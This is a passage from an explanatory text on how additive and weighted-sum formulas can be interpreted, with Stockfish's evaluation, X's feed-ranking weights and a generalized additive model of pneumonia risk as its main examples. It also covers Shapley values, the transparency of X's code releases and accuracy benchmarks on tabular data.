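Searching also makes plain removal more erratic. *The REAL value of chess pieces*, a post on the chess site Lichess by the developer of a browser extension, removes one piece at a time and searches ten moves ahead. A defender's value approaches 100 pawns when removing it allows checkmate, and several defenders can have such values at once. One bishop got a nonsensical value because the position without it was invalid. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, checks positions more strictly and, according to its release notes, shuts down when it receives an invalid one. Anyone who repeats these experiments with it will have to filter out invalid positions first.

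The number of positions to evaluate also limits the method. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, which takes around five minutes on a laptop. Sobczyk's position has 23 pieces and so 8.4 million subsets. At a tenth of a second each, evaluating them all would take nearly ten days. Above Spinnato's limit, the method has to rely on a sample of the subsets.

A simpler game gives better evidence on whether such values identify the right pieces. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, trained a neural network to play Breakthrough, where the first player to get a piece to the far side wins. He then deleted pieces and let the games continue. The player to move won 51% of games from roughly level positions. Deleting the piece with the highest estimated Shapley value cut this to 38%, and deleting the one with the lowest raised it to 58%. He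 also tested how well seven methods singled out the piece that would win the game two moves later. Estimated Shapley values were among the best, and plain removal was the worst.

### Dividing the score among concepts

A chess player may prefer an explanation based on king safety or passed pawns to one based on pieces. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) used the classical terms to describe the network. For each of 100,000 positions, they calculated the classical terms and the static scores from both of Stockfish 14.1's evaluations. They then fitted a weighted sum of the terms to the network's scores.

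Here the Shapley value divides r², the proportion of the variation in scores that the weighted sum reproduces, among the terms. Each term's share depends on how much the fit improves when that term is added. The shares are calculated over 100,000 positions together, so they don't show how much each term contributes to the score of any single position.

| Term | Share for the network | Share for the classical score |
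|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Seven others | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Sum | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The classical column adds up to 1, as it should for a score that is the sum of these terms. The network's column should add up to the r² of its fit. It adds up to about 0.75, but according to the paper's text, the fit explains less than 50% of the variation. Both figures can't be right for the same fit, so the network's shares are best read as a rough ranking.

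King safety shows the largest relative drop, from 0.086 to 0.019. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has found a better way to judge the king's safety, because when they inspected positions on which the evaluations disagreed, the classical formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen near the king. The number is low because one hand-written formula for king safety predicts little of the network's output. The method can't credit whatever the network calculates in its place, because the vocabulary has no name for it.

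### Why the developers deleted the formula

In the first tests in 2020, the network was around 90 Elo points stronger than the classical evaluation. By August 2023, when the developers removed the classical evaluation, the gap had grown to about 250. Elo points measure playing strength, and a player rated 250 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 81%.

Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers' note on deleting the formula, reports that the deletion weakened the engine by only about 2 points. The loss was small because the engine rarely used the formula any more, only for positions that a large difference in material had nearly decided, where the formula's speed made up for its inaccuracy. The deletion removed roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code. The developers had kept the formula partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network, but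 it hadn't. The note calls the formula "probably the best of its class" but doesn't mention explanation as a reason for keeping it.

Some hand-picked chess ideas have since returned as inputs to the network. A change recorded in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) added inputs for pairs of pieces where one attacks the other, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. A person can see which of these inputs are on, but their effect on the evaluation still depends on the layers above. They also make it harder to isolate a single piece's contribution, because removing the piece switches off every pair it belongs to.

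### The score and the move

The classical list explained the static score of one position. Stockfish chooses moves by comparing the static scores of possible later positions, so even this list never explained why it played a particular move. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second.

Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's possible replies lead to static scores of +2.0 and −3.0. After the second, they lead to +0.2 and +0.1. The search assumes that Black will pick the reply worst for White, so the first move is worth −3.0 and the second +0.1, and the engine plays the second. It rejects the first move because of a single strong reply by Black, and nothing in the list for the current position refers to that reply.

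One could print the classical list for each of the two positions that decided the choice of move, scored −3.0 and +0.1, and compare the two lists line by line. That might show that the first move loses a knight. It would not show why those two positions decided the choice and the other two did not, which depends on taking the minimum over Black's replies and then the maximum over White's moves. Neither operation is a sum, and even for the minimum of two numbers, Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the credit differently.

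## A social media feed whose published formula is still a weighted sum

Stockfish's developers replaced a sum with a neural network, but X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter, uses both. A network predicts how a user will react to a post, and a weighted sum combines the predictions into a score that largely determines where the post appears in that user's feed. X published the weights in August 2026, so anyone can see how much a predicted like or complaint counts, but the weights don't explain why the network predicts that a particular person will like a particular post.

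### EdgeRank

Facebook's early formula had no such hidden layer, at least as the company described it. At its developer conference in 2010, Facebook presented the ranking of its News Feed under the name EdgeRank. An edge was anything a person did to a story, such as posting it, liking it or commenting on it. The score was a sum over all of a story's edges:

score = Σ affinity × weight × decay

Affinity measured how close the viewer was to the person who created the edge. The weight depended on the type of action, with a comment worth more than a like, and the decay factor shrank as the edge got older. Facebook didn't publish the values, so the numbers here are invented. A close friend's comment from yesterday might add 0.8 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.6, and an acquaintance's like from an hour ago might add 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The post's score would then be 1.78.

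Each edge's contribution is exact, and an absent edge adds nothing. Within an edge, the three factors multiply together, so the 1.6 comes entirely from their interaction.

By 2013 Facebook had moved to a learned model. Lars Backstrom, an engineering manager for News Feed, told the trade site Marketing Land that it had as many as 100,000 weights. That is too many for anyone to read through. A learned model can have many weights for each input, so we can't infer from this figure how many things about a story Facebook considered, though people often repeat it as 100,000 "factors".

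### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on GitHub on March 31, 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Robison (2023) reported in Fortune that Musk presented the release as radical transparency that would expose any "shadow banning", the practice of hiding people's posts without telling them.

In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan picked out one formula as the most important thing in the release. No major platform had published its equivalent before. For each tweet that might appear in a user's feed, learned models estimate the probability that this user will take various actions. The score is

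score = Σ weight × P(action)

with one term for each action. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile. A reply that the tweet's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. Negative feedback such as muting the author had −74, and a report −369.

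Narayanan concluded from the large negative weights that users could improve their feeds by telling Twitter what they didn't want. Twitter also appeared not to reward tweets for making people pause while scrolling. He welcomed this because people stare at many things they would never choose to see.

But he pointed out that the formula wasn't even in the code. Twitter changed the weights too often to store them there and had to publish them separately. It revised the file soon after the release. (That may be why some accounts still give a reply as worth 27 retweets and not 13.5.)

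Twitter also withheld the trained models and the data used to train them, since releasing either would have violated users' privacy. Nobody outside the company could therefore work out why Twitter had recommended a particular tweet to a particular person. For most kinds of rule violation, it did not release the code for training the detection models either, which it could use to move a tweet down the feed without removing it.

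The code multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by 2 to 4, but Narayanan warned that this didn't mean two to four times as many readers. A higher score moves a tweet up some feeds, and whether users there react to it affects who sees it next. The increase in readers could therefore be smaller or larger than the multiplier.

### The 2026 releases

On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days and again every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). X published the code on January 20. A transformer based on Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, now made all the predictions. (For how transformers combine their inputs, see "A large language model and the words in its prompt.") It used the user's history, which includes likes, replies, time spent on posts, profile visits, blocks and mutes, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline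 Algorithm*.

In the repository's introduction, X (2026) said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This refers to the inputs the system uses to judge relevance. People still chose which actions to predict and how much each should count, and the formula was the same weighted sum as in 2023. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that this time X withheld the weights "for security reasons". In May X added a small trained version of the model that outsiders could run.

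X finally published the working weights on August 13. The table applies some of them, as listed in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), to one post and one viewer. The probabilities are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | +0.0250 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.0400 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.005 | +0.0050 |
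| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | +0.0200 |
| Sharing by copying the link | 20 | 0.001 | +0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.0432 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 |
| Total | | | +0.0434 |

The full sum also gave a weight of 5 each to quoting a post and sending it in a private message, 4 to following the author, −58.8 to muting the author and −31.2 to blocking them. X had also begun to reward time spent on a post, even if the viewer took no action. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, reports a weight of 0.004 for each second the viewer is likely to spend on the post. If the model supplies plain seconds, ten of them add 0.04, more than the like adds in the table.

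The contributions add up exactly, and the baseline is a post that nobody would react to. Against that baseline, the chance of a "not interested" click counts against every post. If the baseline were an average post instead, a below-average chance of that click would count in a post's favour. For example, if the average probability were 0.002, this post's 0.001 would contribute +0.0432 instead of −0.0432. The average is the more natural comparison for a feed, because a post only has to outscore the other candidates.

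X has kept changing the weights. By early December 2026 it had raised the weight for a like to 0.708, lowered that for a click to 0.274, and changed that for "not interested" to −55.72 in four steps, the first two of exactly 10% each. Those three changes alone reduce the total in the table from 0.0434 to 0.0287 for the same post, viewer and predictions. The weights for mutes, blocks and reports had not changed since August.

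### One report and 468 likes

Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5, got 468, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The claim spread so quickly that X's developers, according to Antipov, added an explanation to the code on August 14.

The weights multiply probabilities, and the sum doesn't include how many people have liked or reported the post. In the table, a 0.0001 chance of a report subtracts 0.0234 and a 0.05 chance of a like adds 0.025, so they nearly cancel. A report would count 468 times as much as a like only if X predicted that a viewer was as likely to report the post as to like it.

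X also explains that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would be 0.468 times the size of the like term. For a typical post, then, the risk of a report subtracts less than half of what the chance of a like adds. X gave reports a large weight because such a rare event would otherwise hardly affect the score.

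A weight is the effect of one whole unit of its input, but these inputs are probabilities, and some are usually far smaller than others. In the table, copying the link has fifty times the weight of a click but contributes half as much. The same caution applied to the rent formula, but nobody would compare 12 euros per square metre with −25 euros per kilometre and decide that distance matters twice as much as area. The mistake is easier to make with probabilities because they all run from 0 to 1. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* makes it with the 2023 weights when it equates one reply that the author engages with to 150 likes.

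The sum subtracts nothing when somebody reports a post, although the misreading also suggests that a group could bury a post by reporting it together. According to X's comments in the code, as Antipov describes them, reports can still change later predictions, mainly for people who behave like those who reported the post. X also counts a report for ranking only if the post had appeared in the home feed of the person reporting it, so people who follow a link from a group chat to report a post shouldn't have the same effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is cautious about mass reporting because the reports might still affect moderation or other systems outside the formula.

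### Where the probabilities come from

The formula shows that expected likes added 0.025 to the score in the table, but it doesn't explain why X put the chance of a like at 0.05. The transformer computes that probability from the post and the viewer's whole history jointly.

This explanation is exact, and it is complete if the features are the predicted actions. But users and authors are more likely to care about other features, such as a word in the post or something the viewer liked last week, and the table doesn't list any of these.

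The additivity axiom from the first section shows what it would take to go further. Because the score is a weighted sum of predictions, an input's Shapley value for the score is the same weighted sum of its Shapley values for the predictions:

φᵢ(score) = Σ weight × φᵢ(P(action))

Suppose a viewer liked a football post yesterday, and this raises the predicted chance that they will like today's football post by 0.02 and lowers the predicted chance that they will press "not interested" by 0.0005. With the August weights, yesterday's like contributes 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 through the first prediction and −43.2 × −0.0005 = 0.0216 through the second, for a total of 0.0316. About two thirds of its effect comes through the prediction for "not interested", a button the viewer never pressed.

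The sum is therefore easy to explain, and the difficulty is in finding the 0.02 and the 0.0005. This requires running the network repeatedly on a real user's private history with parts of it removed, which an outsider can't do even with the full list of weights.

An author on X can look up how many points each input is worth but doesn't know the inputs, which are X's predictions about other people. A loan applicant is in nearly the opposite position. They know their own answers on the form, but the lender doesn't have to tell them how many points each answer is worth.

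### After the sum

One design choice makes the sum easier to interpret. The transformer scores each candidate post without access to the others, so the total depends only on the post and the viewer. X then adjusts it in ways that often do depend on other posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists five steps, in this order:

- If the total is negative, the code squeezes it into a narrow band just above zero. Such posts keep their order among themselves and rank below all the rest.
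- The code can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the 15th or 16th place. In August the author needed fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 views.
- Further posts by the same author lose part of their score. The second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%.
- Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%. So do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
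- Among roughly the top 150, a selection step trades score against variety and drops posts that are too similar to others.

Some of these steps distort a list of contributions less than others. A percentage discount shrinks every term by the same proportion. If the post in the table comes from a stranger who already has a higher-scoring post in the feed, its score is 0.0434 × 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.0203, and each contribution falls to 47% of its former size.

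Dividing the lost 0.0231 between the two discounts is harder because the split depends on which one the code applies first. The discount for repeated authors removes 0.0163 if applied first and 0.0122 if applied second, when there is less left to reduce. The Shapley value assigns it the average, 0.0142, and assigns the other 0.0088 to the discount for strangers.

When the code lifts a post to 15th or 16th place, no term in the weighted sum explains its position, because the target for the lift comes from the scores of the posts already there. A list of what each input contributed to a post's score also can't explain why the variety step dropped that post for resembling another one.

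X's weights also include an interaction. When the viewer and the author of an original post follow each other, the reply weight is 20 instead of 5. A 0.004 chance of a reply then contributes 0.08 instead of 0.02. The extra 0.06 requires both the mutual follow and the expected reply, like the output of AND. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* stresses that a friend's post gains almost nothing if the viewer is unlikely to reply, so X isn't promoting friends' posts as such.

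A high score doesn't guarantee that a post appears. X selects 50 posts and shows 35, partly because a separate system removes some for spam, violence and other reasons. That system is stricter with posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so X may show a post to an account's followers but hide it from other users. X may also reorder posts so that advertisements appear only next to suitable ones.

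### Whether this counts as transparency

X presented the August release as a way for people to find out whether the platform limits their reach and why they see what they see. In a TechCrunch interview quoted by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said that outsiders could run some of the systems, including the ranker, and that people would be "fairly shocked" at how much X was releasing. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Coleman wanted people to audit and criticise the code, and that some academics had seen it in advance.

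X also began testing a tool that lets users download a summary of any labels that may have limited their posts' visibility in the past month. According to Social Media Today, Coleman suggested that users give the code and their account data to a language model and ask what affects their posts. The model could then find the weights and discounts, and perhaps a label that explains a sudden drop in readers. It couldn't calculate the weighted sum, because that requires the predictions for each viewer.

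The best-known criticism predates the August release. In February, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the January code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, said researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data can be biased whatever else its designers consider.

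The August release supplied the weights that critics had complained were missing. It also included the code X uses to train and run the model, but provided synthetic data and reduced configurations for experiments instead of users' records. Foroughifar's objection therefore stands, and so does Narayanan's from 2023. He argued that data matters much more than code here, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than the same algorithm trained on different data.

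The 2023 version and the new one both multiply weights by predicted probabilities. Lazzaroni, one of the critics, was therefore wrong to tell Engadget that the 2023 version scored posts by their real numbers of likes and shares and that only the new one uses predictions. The difference is that the older system also relied on many inputs that engineers had designed, and a reader of the code could at least see what those were.

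Hand-written code can also expose things a company would prefer to keep quiet. Readers of the 2023 release found code that tracked particular groups of users, and Twitter quickly deleted it. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* says the earlier code revealed a preference for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republicans. Twitter said the deleted code collected statistics on how often the system served tweets from specific groups, according to a note on the deletion reproduced by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Collecting statistics doesn't change a score, but CSMaP points out that such figures could influence which changes engineers release.

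The Leibniz institute's larger argument is that any such political preference would now be inside the trained model, where nobody can find it by reading the code. A model that learns from likes, replies and reposts will favour whatever attracts them, which in the institute's view means populist and right-wing content. The institute inferred this from how the model learns and did not test the model itself. But it is right to look there, because the model's predicted probabilities could be politically biased even if all the weights in the table were neutral.

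Publishing code also doesn't prove that a company runs it. Musk promised in July to have outside reviewers check the live system against the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The public code is incomplete, too. By early December the repository contained a rule that gives posts that fish for replies no credit for predicted replies, but not the last switch that turns the rule on, so an outsider can't tell whether the reply weight for such a post is 5 or 0.

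### What the feed does to people

The sum uses the same weight for a reply whether the viewer is pleased or angry when writing it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found X's algorithm wrongly counts outrage as interest and fills people's feeds accordingly. Someone reading the formula could suspect this, but researchers have to study users and what they want to see to confirm it.

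The same goes for the feed's effects on political opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 American users. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The switch had no significant effect on which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

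The experiment is a removal test on the whole algorithm, with the chronological feed as the baseline. It measures an effect outside the formula's output, but it can't show how much of that effect comes from the weights, the predictions or the later adjustments. It also took place before the Grok-based model replaced the old system.

People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift back. With a fixed function, adding an input and then removing it restores the original output. Here the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch, so those activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

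## Pneumonia risk predicted by a learned model that stays additive

X's weighted sum is easy to read, but its inputs come from a neural network that nobody can interpret. A generalized additive model has no such network. It is also learned from data, but it is still a sum in which each term depends on only one or two features. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used one to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was as accurate as less readable models, and reading it revealed a pattern that would have endangered patients.

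### Curves in place of weights

The statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the formula is

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₙ(xₙ) + a few two-feature terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A credit scorecard also uses them and has the same form, but without the two-feature terms. A scorecard's curves have steps because each input is split into bands, which people usually choose. In the pneumonia model, the computer also learns the shape of each curve. A two-feature term is a surface, which can be shown as a heat map.

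The explainable boosting machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced under that name, fits the curves a little at a time. It starts with the same prediction for everyone and computes each patient's residual, which is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted probability. It then fits a small decision tree to the residuals using only one feature. For age, the tree might split patients at 67 and assign one number to each group. The algorithm adds a small fraction of those numbers to the age curve, updates the residuals and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature, it returns to the first. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that the order of the features matters little because the steps are small.

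The finished age curve is the sum of all the age trees. Since each tree uses only age, the curve depends on age alone, however many trees went into it.

After fitting a curve for each single feature, the algorithm ranks pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain, and adds terms for the best ones. Caruana and colleagues chose how many pairs to keep by testing on patients held back from the fitting. They kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which, with the 46 single features, gave the model 56 terms.

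### One patient's score

The patient below is invented. The constant corresponds to a death rate of 10%, and the contributions for age and temperature follow the curves Caruana and colleagues describe. The other two are illustrative.

| Term | This patient | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.20 |
| Age | 82 | +0.20 |
| Temperature | 41.6 °C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.30 |
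| Age and cancer together | 82, no cancer | +0.10 |
| All other terms | | 0.00 |
| Total | | −1.20 |

To turn the total into a probability, we compute 1 / (1 + e^1.20), which is about 23%. As with the scorecard, the contributions are exact for the log-odds but not for the probability.

Each term averages zero over the patients in the training data, so the average score is the baseline, and deleting a term is the same as giving every patient its average contribution. A test that was never ordered, however, can still change a patient's score. The data record a missing blood urea nitrogen result as 0, and the curve at 0 lowers the predicted risk, presumably because doctors skip the test for patients who look healthy. The pair term for age and cancer is listed separately, so its contribution doesn't have to be split between them.

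### What the curves exposed

The data cover 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. Caruana and colleagues fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
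| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The second column comes from a much larger dataset, with 3,956 features for each patient. The differences for pneumonia are small, so they are better evidence that additivity didn't reduce accuracy here than that it improved it. Most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from its curves. Medical experts had divided continuous features into bands for the logistic regression, with ten bands for age, and the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used the same bands.

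In the mid-1990s, researchers used these data to find out whether a computer could identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a different program, which learned readable rules, had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, when doctors know that it raises the risk. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing and used logistic regression instead. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

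The additive model's asthma term was also negative, and so were its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the project had not noticed. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of his talk, Caruana says the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the readable rules happened not to include.

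### Right about the model, wrong about the disease

Hospitals in the study usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients overall. Caruana (2017) notes in slides that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. The negative term for asthma therefore described the model exactly, and probably also gave a fair description of what had happened to these patients.

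A doctor deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs to know what would happen to that patient without intensive care, but the data contain few such cases. If a hospital acted on the prediction of low risk, it would withhold the treatment that had kept the risk low.

Testing doesn't catch this, because the test patients received the same care. In later slides, Caruana (2022) points out that predicting these patterns makes a model more accurate on the test set. He considers the unrepaired model a good one for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to people under the care they usually get.

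An additive model is easy to repair. The asthma term can be set to zero or redrawn as positive without changing any other term. The new value has to come from doctors, since the data don't contain it. Dropping asthma from the data and refitting the model would be riskier, because the terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease could take over part of the pattern.

Someone also has to recognise that the pattern is wrong. That was easy for asthma, but the age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86 that Caruana and colleagues could not explain with confidence. The first might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and the second might be an accident of the sample. The heart rate curve looked strange because 91% of patients were recorded as 0, for "normal or not measured", and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The curve in that range is therefore not based on any patients.

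### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build interpretable models for such decisions. Trying to explain opaque ones afterwards, she says, perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm. One reason is that post-hoc explanations often only approximate the model, as the CFPB warned lenders. The list of terms in an additive model can't have this fault, because the model computes its output by adding up those terms.

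*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that also favors interpretable models, puts the burden of proof on those who use opaque ones. It says it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model, and objects that most people never try to build an equally accurate interpretable one.

The usual reply is that such models cannot handle some tasks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate, though they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. In an extreme case, the output is 1 whenever an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. If all eight input combinations are equally common, knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output, so a model limited to single features and pairs can only guess.

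Raw data such as images are even harder to model additively. A dog could be anywhere in a photo, so the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence that the photo shows one. Rudin includes computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could replace opaque ones, but those models would have to be interpretable in some way other than a curve for each pixel.

### How much accuracy additivity costs on tables

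Loan files and hospital records are tables, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 51 such datasets and rated them in Elo points, as in chess, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000.

| Model | Default settings | Tuned, with several versions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 856 | 919 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,201 |
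| Explainable boosting machine | 1,202 | 1,292 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,229 | 1,446 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,206 | 1,532 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,246 | 1,569 |

With default settings, the explainable boosting machine is level in Elo rating with LightGBM, whose trees can combine many features. Tuning helps LightGBM far more, leaving it 240 points ahead, so it should win about 80% of comparisons between the two. Elo ratings don't measure the size of each win. In terms of error, the best model on each dataset had on average 14% less than the tuned explainable boosting machine, 8% less than LightGBM and 31% less than the linear model.

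The average hides large differences between datasets. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) fitted explainable boosting machines with and without pair terms. The pairs raised the AUC only from 0.928 to 0.929 on the Adult dataset, but cut the error from 99.8 to 49.4 on Bikeshare, which records bicycle rentals. Koike attributes this drop to strong interactions. A morning rush that happens only on working days could be one.

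*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was reliably better than the rest, and a dataset's characteristics did little to predict which method would do best.

Meanwhile the most accurate models have extended their lead over additive ones. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance, for instance on synthetic tables. The user supplies a table of past cases along with a new case, and the network predicts the outcome without further fitting. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's strongest model scores 1,910 points on TabArena, against 1,404 for tuned LightGBM. These ratings aren't comparable with those of 2025, because the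 competing models have changed, and the published table doesn't include an explainable boosting machine. But a gap of 506 points means winning about 95% of comparisons with LightGBM, which was itself well ahead of the additive model.

That lead is less certain on data like a hospital's. Prior Labs reports that tuned conventional neural networks still do best on very large tables, on periods later than the training data, and on groups missing from it, such as patients of a new hospital. On smaller tables, TabPFN-3.5 roughly matches them for later periods and missing groups. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tested the previous version, TabPFN-3, on clinical data. The model scored higher than XGBoost on diabetes (0.842 to 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 to 0.885), but lower on two collections of intensive care records (0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792).

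The claim that additive models match the best alternatives on tables in general is no longer plausible, though Rudin's argument also covers other interpretable models. On a particular table, an additive model may lose almost no accuracy, but the only way to find out is to fit both kinds and compare. Even then, a higher test score may not be worth having. On the pneumonia data, a model that captured the asthma pattern more precisely would have scored higher and been more dangerous. The two approaches can also be combined. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes *GAMformer*, a foundation model that outputs the curves of an additive model.

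### Different curves, same predictions

An additive model can be completely open and still not have a single correct set of curves. One reason is that features overlap. If two features always have the same value in the data, a model in which one contributes 0.6 and the other nothing makes the same predictions for those data as a model in which each contributes 0.3. Their predictions differ only when the two features differ, and the data contain no such cases.

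Something close to this happened in the readmission model. For one high-risk patient, the four largest contributions were the number of hospital stays ever (+0.31), in the past twelve months (+0.30), in the past six (+0.28) and in the past three (+0.21). A stay last month counts in all four. As a single feature, hospital stays might have contributed about 1.1, more than five times as much as the next item, an antibiotic. Caruana and colleagues warn that, as on a scorecard, adding or removing a feature and refitting would change the terms for correlated ones. (Correlated features also cause trouble for post-hoc methods; see "Loan decisions made by boosted trees".)

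Pair terms create a second kind of freedom, and this one doesn't depend on gaps in the data. Suppose fever and fast breathing together add 0.8 to the log-odds, while either alone adds nothing. Here are three ways to write that down, each in the order fever + breathing + pair:

| Patient has | Total | Version A | Version B | Version C (plus a constant of 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 + 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 |
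| Fever only | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0.8 + 0 − 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 |
| Fast breathing only | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0.8 − 0.8 | −0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | −0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 |

Each patient gets the same prediction from every version. But in A, fever by itself is harmless and the combination is dangerous, while in B each symptom is dangerous and the combination is protective. A doctor who saw only the fever curve would read 0, 0.8 or 0.2 for the same patient, depending on the version.

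Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, choose version C. Under their rule, a pair term may contain only what single-feature terms cannot express. To apply it, we subtract each row's average from the pair table in version A and add it to the fever curve, then do the same with the columns and the breathing curve. We then move any average left in the curves into the constant. This gives C if the four kinds of patient are equally common.

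The result is unique only for a given mix of patients, so it still depends on a choice of baseline. If each symptom affects one patient in ten, independently of the other, the same procedure gives a patient with both symptoms 0.07 for fever, 0.07 for breathing and 0.65 for the pair, plus a constant of 0.01.

Lengerich and colleagues found that this matters in practice. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the raw term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed the error. The algorithm of Caruana and colleagues is less prone to this problem because it fits the curves for single inputs before the terms for pairs. Even so, in a model of deaths in intensive care, purifying the pair terms visibly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen.

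### How many terms a person can use

Caruana and colleagues recommend showing experts every term, in a familiar order, if there are fewer than about 50. With many more, they think nobody could feasibly examine them all carefully, so they suggest sorting the terms by importance. They base this advice on experience rather than a test on readers, though the experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others also favoured models with few features.

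The readmission model has 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues print the six that raise each patient's risk most. For the patient with many hospital stays, those six add 1.49 to the log-odds of readmission. The model puts this patient's risk at 93%, which is about 4.95 above the average rate of 9% in log-odds, so the six terms account for about 30% of the increase. For a second patient, six drugs add 1.54, which multiplies the odds of readmission by 4.7 (the paper says it triples them) and again accounts for only about a third of the increase. Caruana and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, which is still a lot to read at a bedside.

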